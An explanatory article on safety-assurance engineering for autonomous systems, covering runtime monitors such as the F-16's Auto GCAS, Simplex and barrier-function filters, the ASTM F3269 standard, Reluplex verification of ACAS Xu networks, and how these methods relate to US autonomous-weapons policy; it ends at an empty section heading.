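# How safety assurance research for civilian autonomy flows into weapons systems

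## What is safety assurance, and what counts as its transfer to weapons?

Safety assurance is the work of producing confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable risk. Engineers do this work for airliners, medical devices and nuclear power plants, and more recently for autonomous cars, drones and aircraft. Armed forces want the same confidence in their autonomous machines, some of which carry weapons, and they use many of the same methods. Methods also move from military to civilian use, and some that now protect civilian pilots began in fighter jets.

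Ground-collision monitors, which keep aircraft from flying into terrain, show transfer in both directions between civilian and military aviation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. The company developed it jointly with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, the US civil space and aeronautics agency. NASA later adapted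 the technology for private aircraft and small drones. According to NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System*, researchers tested the new version on a Cirrus SR22, a small private aeroplane, running the program on a mobile device. The civilian version warns the pilot but does not take control of the aircraft.

Shield AI, an American defence company, is developing a related monitor for combat drones. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the company flew a ground-collision monitor on a Cessna 170 light aircraft, where it called out "Pull Up" at simulated terrain. In August, the company tested the monitor on a remote-control aircraft flown by Hivemind, its software that replaces a human pilot. When Hivemind planned a route into a simulated hill, the monitor intervened. Shield AI wants the monitor to work on aircraft ranging from small drones to Collaborative Combat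 Aircraft, the jet-powered drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside crewed fighters.

The public record does not yet show that last step. Hivemind first flew on one of these combat drones, the YFQ-44A, in February 2026, but Shield AI's announcement, *Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A Aircraft* (2026), does not mention the collision monitor. The War Zone (2026) reported that when a YFQ-44A fired its first missile that July, it flew with Lattice, the software of its manufacturer, Anduril. The pairing of the Cessna and the armed drone is therefore still a plan, unlike the documented pairing of the F-16 and the Cirrus.

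### The working vocabulary

Six terms recur throughout the subject. The examples in the table all concern the same imaginary driverless shuttle bus on a hospital campus.

| Term | Meaning | The hospital shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its specification | Engineers measure whether the shuttle stops within the ten metres that its specification allows. |
| Validation | Checking that the specification fits the real need | They watch patients step out of a doorway, see that ten metres is too long, and change the figure. |
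| Runtime assurance | A design in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it before it breaks a safety limit | A simple braking program takes over when the driving software heads for a wall. |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment | The operator gives the regulator a document arguing, from test records and a list of hazards, that the shuttle is safe enough to carry patients on this campus. |
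| Operational design domain | The conditions (place, weather, traffic, speed) in which an automated system is meant to work | The shuttle runs on campus roads, in daylight, without snow, at up to 20 km/h. |
| Test and evaluation | The military process of trying a system out and judging the results; developmental testing helps designers, operational testing checks use in realistic conditions | The nearest civilian equivalent is a season of trial runs, on a closed track at first and later among real patients and ambulances. |

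Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). A hospital shuttle can pass every check against its specification and still not do what the hospital needs.

### Why learned software strains certification

Certification is the decision that a system conforms to the standards for its class. In the older way of certifying software, the developer writes down requirements for what the program must do, then shows that each one has code that fulfils it and a test that checks it. The standards can be very strict. Hobbs and colleagues note that developers in commercial aviation have to deal with any failure likely to happen more than about once in a billion flight hours.

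A neural network breaks the link between requirement and code. Its programmers write a training procedure, which produces a huge table of numbers that determines the network's behaviour. No line of code corresponds to "stop for a person in a wheelchair", so an inspector could read every line and learn almost nothing about whether the shuttle will stop. The requirement is also hard to write, because nobody can describe in words all the ways a wheelchair may look to a camera at dusk. In practice, developers use a collection of example pictures instead.

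Testing fills only part of the gap. A small change in the input to a modern model may cause a chaotic change in the output, as Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the US defence department's artificial intelligence office, point out in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. A pass on one picture is therefore weak evidence about a nearly identical one. A test report can also go out of date while the software is in service, because models drift: some keep learning after delivery, and others meet conditions that their training data did not contain.

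Runtime assurance appeals to engineers because it avoids much of this. They can verify the simple monitor with the older methods without having to verify the learned controller, and they need not repeat the work each time someone retrains the controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the monitor should add to existing confidence in the controller, not substitute for it.

### How US policy classifies weapons

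The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), classifies weapons mainly by who or what selects the target.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that attacks without waiting for permission but lets the operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.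 Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in roughly these terms, with an operator "on the loop".

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a person piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition, and chose the target, which the munition could chase by itself if the radio link failed. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model wherever they appear.

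These categories depend on intended use as much as on machinery. Just Security cites an interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each Altius attack, although the drone could fly the entire mission alone. By his account, the Altius is capable of operating as an autonomous weapon but is used as a semi-autonomous one. A change in operating rules could therefore reclassify it, perhaps with very little new engineering. The YFQ-44A raises a similar question. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon, but it also quotes a general who says the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true, but how much the human operator decides then depends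 on how wide the pilot sets the parameters.

The definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive, and no replacement text appears to be public as of early December. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should cover the software that assigns targets to whole groups of drones as well as the drones themselves.

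### Safe, effective and lawful

A weapon is safe if it causes no accidents, effective if it does its task, and lawful in use if that use complies with the law of war, which forbids, among other things, deliberate attacks on civilians. A weapon can have any one of these properties without the others. A torpedo that never explodes in its tube and always sinks the ship its crew aims at is safe and effective, but firing it at a hospital ship is still a war crime. A gun that occasionally bursts its own barrel may be effective and lawful to use, but it is unsafe.

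Safety and effectiveness usually overlap in a civilian machine, because a shuttle that does its task well delivers its passengers unhurt. A weapon's task, however, is to destroy something. In the Directive's glossary, the Pentagon explains that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, and it includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war allows. Because this test depends heavily on intention, a weapon that exactly carries out a commander's unlawful order to attack civilians has not failed in this sense. Lawfulness therefore needs its own checks, and separate clauses of the Directive require lawyers to review the weapon and the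 people who use it to obey the law of war.

Military writing on assurance tends to merge safety with effectiveness. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for confidence that a system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". They also count damage to "mission outcomes" as a harm, so a missed target and an injured bystander can appear in the same list of hazards. This merging also extends to civilian systems. Hobbs and colleagues include mission failure among the losses that a safe system avoids, in an article that covers road vehicles and walking robots. A claim that a weapon is "assured" may therefore be largely a claim that it hits its intended target. The ground-collision monitor separates safety from effectiveness more clearly. It keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground whether the aircraft is carrying passengers or missiles, and it does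 not affect whom the missiles hit.

### Four kinds of transfer

Methods can pass between civilian and weapons work through shared code or tools, shared standards, shared people and funding, and shared ideas. The distinctions matter because each route has a different kind of evidence.

Shared code is the most tangible form of transfer. NASA lists private aircraft and the F-16 fleet as users of its improved collision-avoidance system. In July 2026 Honeywell Aerospace, a large avionics maker, agreed to use Shield AI's Hivemind development kit to build flight software for commercial and defence aircraft, according to a company announcement (Hasson, 2026). The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it is evidence of a plan rather than a finished product.

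Standards can pass between civilian and military projects without anyone sharing software. Shield AI is building its monitor to ASTM F3269-21, a published runtime assurance standard, and plans to meet civil airspace requirements later. Kapusta and colleagues, writing for Pentagon programmes, draw on civilian standards for medical devices and industrial machinery.

People can transfer know-how that isn't written down. Mark Skoog spent decades at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, where he led the development of automatic collision avoidance. He now heads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, Shield AI's partner on the monitor. Civilian and military money and staff have long mixed in this field. Lockheed Martin says its engineers, the Air Force laboratory and NASA spent nearly three decades on the research behind Auto GCAS.

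Ideas are the hardest to trace. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases, runtime assurance and formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a stated property) to military testers, and civilian engineers use all three. This overlap is weak evidence of transfer unless a citation, a contract or a person who has worked in both fields connects them, because either side may have borrowed from the other, or both may have drawn on a common source.

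### Two rival claims

People who accept that this transfer happens can still disagree about its effect. One claim is that it builds restraint norms, which are shared expectations that lead states to refuse, limit or delay a weapon or a use they could otherwise have. On this view, officials who are used to seeing safety evidence can more easily reject a weapon that comes without it. The rival claim is that the transfer mainly makes autonomous weapons easier to field, because assurance is meant to remove doubts about whether they will work as intended, and those doubts are one reason they haven't been fielded.

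Some of the people doing the work openly state the second aim. Kapusta and colleagues blame slow adoption of military AI partly on uncertainty about testing and assurance, and they offer their framework as a way to get it to users faster. According to Hasson's announcement, defence operators would move more quickly from demonstration to deployment, without having to rebuild confidence in every new system. Both are statements of purpose, and neither comes with a measurement of time saved. The Kapusta framework also includes approval gates, where officials could in principle say no.

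The restraint claim gains support when missing evidence or a bad test result stops, delays or limits a weapon that would otherwise have gone ahead. The fielding claim gains support when having the evidence leads to faster approvals or approvals for wider uses. A rule, guidebook or monitor supports neither claim until it changes a decision.

When an approval comes with limits, it can be hard to tell whether assurance restrained the weapon or helped to field it. Suppose officials clear an autonomous drone for use only over open sea, because testers had no evidence for other settings. Assurance restrained the drone if the navy would otherwise have flown it over ports too, but helped to field it if the navy would otherwise not have used it at all. An observer has to know what the alternative was, and the Pentagon rarely lets outsiders find out. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the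 department could not comment on the Directive's review process for any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

Waivers may offer partial evidence on both claims. The Directive lets senior officials request a waiver of its review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress has legislated on notification of these waivers, most recently in a provision that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises. A waiver would suggest that the review was delaying a weapon and that officials were willing to proceed without the review.

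## How can a simple monitor keep an untrusted controller safe?

A neural network that flies an aircraft can affect it only through the commands it sends to the engine and control surfaces. A runtime assurance monitor sits between the network and those parts, and can pass each command on, replace it or change it slightly. The monitor needs a model of how the aircraft moves and a definition of danger, but no information about how the network produced the command. The untrusted controller can therefore be a neural network, conventional code or a human pilot.

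### The Simplex architecture

A well-known version, the Simplex architecture, has four parts. The primary controller does the actual job, such as flying a route, and nobody has fully verified it. The backup controller does something more modest, such as braking to a halt or levelling the wings and climbing, and is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. A monitor predicts whether the machine is about to leave its safe set (the states from which the backup can still keep it within its limits), and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the machine. The parts run in a fast loop:

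1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state that the machine would reach one time step later under that command.
3. If that state is inside the safe set, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it is outside, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give this rule as an equation. With slightly simpler symbols, it is:

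u = d if N(x, d) is in S; otherwise u = b

Here x is the machine's current state (its position, speed and so on), d is the primary controller's command, and b is the backup command. N(x, d) is the predicted next state, S is the safe set, and u is the command the machine receives.

The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it left the safe set earlier, when it could no longer brake in time. A monitor that only checked for contact with the wall would intervene too late.

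A machine that starts in the safe set will stay within its limits. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another state in the safe set. When it rejects a command, the backup takes over, and the backup can keep the machine within its limits from any state in the set. This guarantee doesn't depend on the primary controller. Even if that controller sent random numbers, the machine wouldn't crash, though it would do little useful work.

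Working out the safe set is harder. For a simple machine, engineers can do it in advance and store the answer as a formula. For a complex one the calculation may be intractable, so the monitor instead repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre on board, checking that it avoids every hazard and ends in a state the machine can hold indefinitely. A car can stand still, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it may circle in clear air instead. Simulation works better than a stored formula when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run.

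Designers also have to decide when the primary controller gets control back. If the primary controller takes over the moment the danger passes, the machine may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. Some designs keep the backup in control until the machine meets a separate condition or a person resets it.

### Pulling up in time: a worked example

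For example, an aircraft might be descending towards flat ground at 100 metres per second. Its backup manoeuvre is a pull-up that accelerates it upward at 40 metres per second squared, roughly a 5 g pull minus gravity. The pull-up starts half a second after the monitor triggers it, and the designers want a 50-metre margin above the ground.

The pull-up stops the descent in 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 seconds. The aircraft's average downward speed during that time is 50 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres. (The general formula is v²/2a, where v is the speed of descent and a is the upward acceleration.) It also falls 50 metres at full speed during the half-second delay. Adding the 50-metre buffer gives 125 + 50 + 50 = 225 metres, so the monitor must act by that height.

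The recovery distance grows with the square of the speed. At 200 metres per second, the pull-up needs 500 metres and the delay adds 100, so the monitor must act by 650 metres, almost three times as high.

Acting at 500 metres even for the slower descent would keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, but it would also interrupt many descents that the pilot or autopilot was about to end anyway. Most of the difficulty in designing a good monitor is making it act late enough to avoid these unnecessary interruptions.

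### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex is abrupt. The primary controller has full authority above the threshold and none below it. A gentler kind of safety filter, which Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies a control barrier condition. This condition limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the safe set. The nearer the edge, the slower the permitted approach, and at the edge itself the machine may go no further. In symbols, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

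‖u − d‖²

subject to

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the state of the machine, d is the desired command, and u is the command that the filter sends, which must be one that the machine can physically carry out.
- ‖u − d‖² is the squared size of the difference between the two commands.
- h(x) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside.
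- f(x) is how the state would change without any command, and g(x)u is what the command adds. Their sum is the rate at which the state changes.
- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, meaning how much the margin responds to a small change in each part of the state. Multiplied by the rate of change of the state, it gives the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks.
- α is a function that the designers choose. It is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin rises, so it allows faster approaches from further away.

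For the descending aircraft, if we ignore the half-second delay to simplify the arithmetic, the margin h is the height minus the recovery distance and the 50-metre buffer. At 100 metres per second, that is the height minus 175 metres. Suppose the designers choose α(h) = 0.5h, and the primary controller commands a continued descent at a steady speed. With an upward acceleration u, the margin shrinks at 100 − 2.5u metres per second, and the condition requires this rate to be no more than 0.5h. The filter must therefore require an upward acceleration of at least 40 − 0.2h metres per second squared.

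| Height while descending at 100 m/s | Margin h | Smallest upward acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 225 m | No correction needed |
| 300 m | 125 m | 15 m/s² |
| 200 m | 25 m | 35 m/s² |
| 175 m | 0 m | 40 m/s², the full pull-up |

The correction begins at 375 metres, whereas a switch with no delay could act as late as 175 metres. "Smallest change" therefore means the smallest change at each moment, and a gentle filter may intervene much earlier than an abrupt one. Designers can adjust this through α. With α(h) = 2h, the filter would not intervene until 225 metres and would then pull much harder.

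The gradual method needs more computing power than a switch and requires working out the derivatives in its condition. Ravaioli and colleagues automated that step in a toolkit from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), tested it on a simulated group of spacecraft inspecting another spacecraft, and released the code publicly.

### Auto GCAS in service

The F-16's Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes within a set distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time. Its designers chose one fixed manoeuvre over having the computer find an ideal escape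 for each situation. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify, and Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked it because it matched their training.

The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system must not activate during aerial refuelling or when one of its supporting subsystems has failed. To avoid interfering, it must not disrupt landings, and the pilot can turn it off or select smaller buffers for low flying. Preventing collisions comes last because the system protects nobody once the pilot has switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, in which the aircraft pulls away from a collision that was never going to happen, would probably make pilots switch it off.

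An activation counts as a nuisance if it comes before an alert pilot would have acted. In a 1995 study to find that moment, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The results led to the criterion that an activation is acceptable if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. In the worked example, the aircraft would cross the 50-metre buffer in half a second at 100 metres per second, so the monitor would pass, but it would fail with a buffer of 150 metres or more.

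Other machines need a different balance between false alarms and missed dangers. A lift door that reopens unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, while one that fails to detect a person can hurt them, so its designers accept many false alarms. False alarms are still a problem on an aircraft without a pilot, because an operator whose drone keeps abandoning its route also has a reason to disable the monitor.

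The highest published count is on an undated Lockheed Martin page, which says the system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An older AFRL statement gives 10 and 11, with the latest rescue at that time in July 2020. The figures probably differ because they were compiled at different dates. All of them come from organisations that developed the system, and none comes with a count of false activations. Counting a rescue also means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious but harder when a distracted pilot might have looked up in time.

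Even so, the evidence for this system is unusually good for a safety monitor. Ground collisions have caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot says the system has "essentially solved" them on the F-16 models that have carried it longest. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths, but that figure is not a count of deaths prevented. The system reached the F-35 in 2019. In September 2026 the US Navy was about to start fitting it to Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-attack jets, according to Aviation Week (2026).

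Air Force Magazine reported that the system first saved a pilot during a steep strafing attack on a ground target, when it pulled the aircraft up a split second before impact. The monitor's calculation included the aircraft's path and the shape of the terrain but not the target.

### What ASTM and NASA ask of a design

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published its first rules for such monitors in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, has a broader title, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, and may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. Developers use the standard to derive requirements, write them into the specification of the whole aircraft or other larger system, and then verify and validate them there. Following the standard is not enough on its own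 to get an aircraft certified.

ASTM calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which covers any function that hasn't gone through accepted aviation assurance. It may be a neural network or a car component with years of good service but no aviation paperwork. The developer builds four kinds of trusted component around it. These are the monitor, the switch, the backup (which ASTM calls the "recovery function") and an input manager, which checks sensor data before the others use it. For example, the input manager might compare the reported height with the reported rate of climb and reject a height that jumps when the climb rate is zero. A person may serve as the complex function or as a recovery function.

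The standard distinguishes the "predefined bounds", which are the limits of acceptable behaviour, from the trigger threshold, a tighter limit at which the monitor acts. Designers derive the threshold from the bounds. In the worked example, the bound is the ground, or a minimum clearance above it, and the threshold is 225 metres. ASTM treats any violation of a bound as a failure of the runtime assurance system, so the system's designer can't blame the neural network for a crash. The system covers only problems that a monitor can detect and a recovery function can deal with. A monitor that detects engine fires adds no coverage if the aircraft can't respond to one.

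A separate safety assessment of the aircraft determines how rigorously the developer must verify the trusted components. In return for this verification, the developer can upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. ASTM lists lower cost and faster design cycles among the benefits, which appeal to anyone who retrains software often. Shield AI is building its monitor for combat drones to this standard.

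*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), NASA's preliminary guidance for civil aviation, recommends that the monitor be simpler than the system it observes and as independent of it as possible, so that one fault can't disable both. If a single GPS receiver feeds both the autopilot and the monitor, a bad signal can send the aircraft off course without the monitor detecting it. The paper also recommends that designers analyse the hazards the monitor itself introduces and record its data for later investigation.

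The main disagreement is over how much assurance the primary controller still needs. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage, though it tells designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor complex function. Brat and Pai say that a monitor does not reduce the obligation to assure the controller. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the controller sends a dangerous command once in 100,000 flight hours, the aircraft has an accident about once in a billion hours, the level that commercial aviation expects. If the controller sends one every ten hours, the accident rate rises to one in 100,000 hours with the same monitor. The monitor's real miss rate could be higher, because whatever causes the controller to fail may also cause the monitor to fail.

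NASA researchers have also checked the logic of Simplex with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general architecture in the prover's language. Engineers can then fill in the details of a particular drone and leave its AI controller as a black box. The proof yields a requirement for how often the sensors must take a reading, which informal descriptions tend to skip. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second, with a monitor that checks its height once a second, may fall 100 metres past the threshold before the next check, twice the 50-metre buffer in the worked example. Ten checks a second reduce the overshoot to 10 metres. The framework deliberately leaves aside the many practical difficulties of using such a system in an industrial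 product.

### Doing without a verified backup

Verifying a backup in advance is easy when the backup is a braking program. It is much harder when fifteen aircraft have to avoid one another and the only good escape planner is itself a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for advance verification by checking each escape plan as it is made. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.)

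In this design, the primary controller proposes one command. An unverified planner then proposes a sequence that begins with that command and ends in a state the machine can hold indefinitely, such as circling on paths that don't cross. A trusted decision module simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the last one it stored.

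The machine therefore always has a checked safe plan to fall back on, provided it starts with one. The safety theorem follows by induction, because a safe plan can be replaced only by another safe plan. Neither of the unverified controllers can therefore cause a violation. Rejecting every new plan would also be safe, but it would make the system useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

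They tested the idea on models of F-16s that start around a circle and cross to the other side under the control of neural networks. When the networks controlled the aircraft directly, two collided. With the decision module in place, a group of fifteen crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern much like traffic on a roundabout. The drawback is that work otherwise done during design moves to the onboard computer, which has to simulate complete plans in real time. The guarantee also now depends heavily on the accuracy of the computer's model.

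### From single manoeuvres to whole missions

All the monitors described so far protect the vehicle over the next few seconds, but a vehicle can pass every such check and still fail its mission. To address this, Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for drones with a monitor at each level. One keeps the aircraft stable, another checks the guidance commands, a third checks the waypoints, and the top one checks how the mission planner assigns tasks.

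Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built and tested a top-level monitor in a driving simulator. Each simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget. They then introduced faults into the car's high-level commands that could make it skip a checkpoint or take a route it could not finish. Before the car carried out a command, the monitor simulated the consequences several steps ahead and checked that the car would stay safe and could still complete its mission. If either check failed, the car slowed down and kept to its lane.

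In 108 runs with each method, the share of successful missions rose from 0.44 with no monitor to 0.73 with the new monitor. A conventional Simplex monitor also scored 0.44. It detected none of the mission faults, because driving past a checkpoint doesn't put the car at imminent risk of a collision. The share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area fell from 0.31 to 0.15.

These results show a gap in conventional monitors, but the new monitor doesn't offer a guarantee like the one for Simplex. More than a quarter of the missions still failed, and about one run in seven still broke a rule about where the car could go. The main tests also used a planner with hand-written rules, so they provide little evidence about learned planners. Brat and Pai limit their advice to safety-critical monitors and set aside mission-critical ones, which protect the system's performance. A mission-level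 monitor, however, protects both safety and performance. On a military drone, the same technique could keep the aircraft out of a forbidden zone or make it more likely to reach its target, depending on what the designers include in the mission.

### The model, the sensors and the written limits

Every guarantee in this section applies to a mathematical model, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose the aircraft in the worked example is carrying a heavy load and can manage an upward acceleration of only 25 metres per second squared instead of 40. The monitor acts at 225 metres, as designed. After the delay 175 metres remain, but the recovery now needs 200, and the aircraft hits the ground while still descending at about 35 metres per second. Designers can protect against this by calculating with the worst performance they consider possible, which works only if the real performance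 is never worse than that. Here it would raise the threshold to 300 metres, causing more unwanted interventions whenever the aircraft is light.

Bad data can also defeat the monitor. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. If the database in the example placed a hill 60 metres too low, the error would use up the whole buffer and the aircraft would hit the hill even though it performed the recovery correctly. A faulty navigation unit could be worse, since a system with the wrong orientation data might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore tests its own inputs and must not activate if a supporting subsystem has failed. This is sensible in an F-16, where the pilot is still flying. In an uncrewed aircraft, a monitor that shuts itself down leaves only the untrusted controller flying, so the designers need some other response.

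Third, safety depends on the limits a monitor is given. It enforces only those that someone has written down, and they can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues consider a drone that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the virtual boundary of the area where it may fly. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the drone may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in doing so. A single integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs considerably more and takes longer to develop. With separate monitors, someone has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

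Some limits can't go into the list. Sensors can measure height, speed and distance from a boundary, and a formula can compare each with a threshold. But whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is in it, what they are doing and what else is nearby, and no one knows how to write that as a safety margin h(x). An armed drone could stay at a safe height, remain inside its geofence and attack the wrong truck without triggering any of these monitors.

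## What can be proved or tested before an autonomous system is used?

A monitor enforces limits while a machine is running, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether to use the machine. Mathematical proof can show that a property holds for every input in a chosen region, provided people can write that property as a formula. Tests can show how the whole machine behaves, but only in the situations that testers try. Engineers then have to combine the proofs, test results and any monitors into an argument that a sceptical outsider can check.

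### Proving a property of a neural network

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays in a given set for every input in a given region. Suppose the hospital shuttle has a tiny network that reads the distance to an obstacle and commands the brakes. The engineers want to know that it commands braking of at least 2 metres per second squared at every distance from zero to six metres. They can't test every distance because there are infinitely many.

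A solver can still prove the property because many networks consist mainly of simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. It is therefore either active or inactive, and in each state its output follows a straight line. Once the solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly.

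The shuttle's network has two ReLUs, h₁ and h₂, and calculates the braking b from the distance d:

h₁ = max(0, 10 − d)

h₂ = max(0, 4 − d)

b = 0.6h₁ + h₂

Between zero and six metres, h₁ is always active, but h₂ switches off at four metres. The solver therefore has two linear cases to check.

| Distance | State of h₂ | Braking | Weakest braking in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 m | Active | 10 − 1.6d | 3.6 m/s², at 4 m |
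| 4 to 6 m | Inactive | 6 − 0.6d | 2.4 m/s², at 6 m |

A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so a few calculations are enough to prove that the property holds for every distance in the region. If the engineers extend the region to eight metres, the solver finds a counterexample, because the network commands only 1.2 metres per second squared at the far end.

The proved property may still be the wrong one. A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 7.7 metres to stop, so this limit is too weak to protect someone six metres away. The specification would therefore fail validation, even though the engineers have verified that the network meets it.

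The computation grows because each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools have to avoid examining most of the combinations.

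### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an uncrewed aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft, was a good early test for researchers. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified flight computers with limited memory. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

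Engineers had checked the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this was not enough because the networks also give advice for all the situations between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote a solver, Reluplex, based on the simplex method for linear problems (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for monitors). Reluplex first ignores the rule that links each ReLU's input to its output and looks for values that satisfy everything else. It then repairs the ReLUs that break the rule. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. After splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, it could often work out the state of all the others.

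Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units, while each ACAS Xu network has 300. Reluplex proved on 42 networks, in about 11 minutes each, that the system never advises carrying on in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took nearly three hours per network on average, and the checks timed out on four of the 45 networks. Checking one property of a single network took 50 hours.

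In one case, the counterexamples exposed a poor specification rather than a dangerous network. The researchers expected that "carry on" would never receive the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, but Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which avoids sudden reversals.

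### What verifiers can handle in 2026

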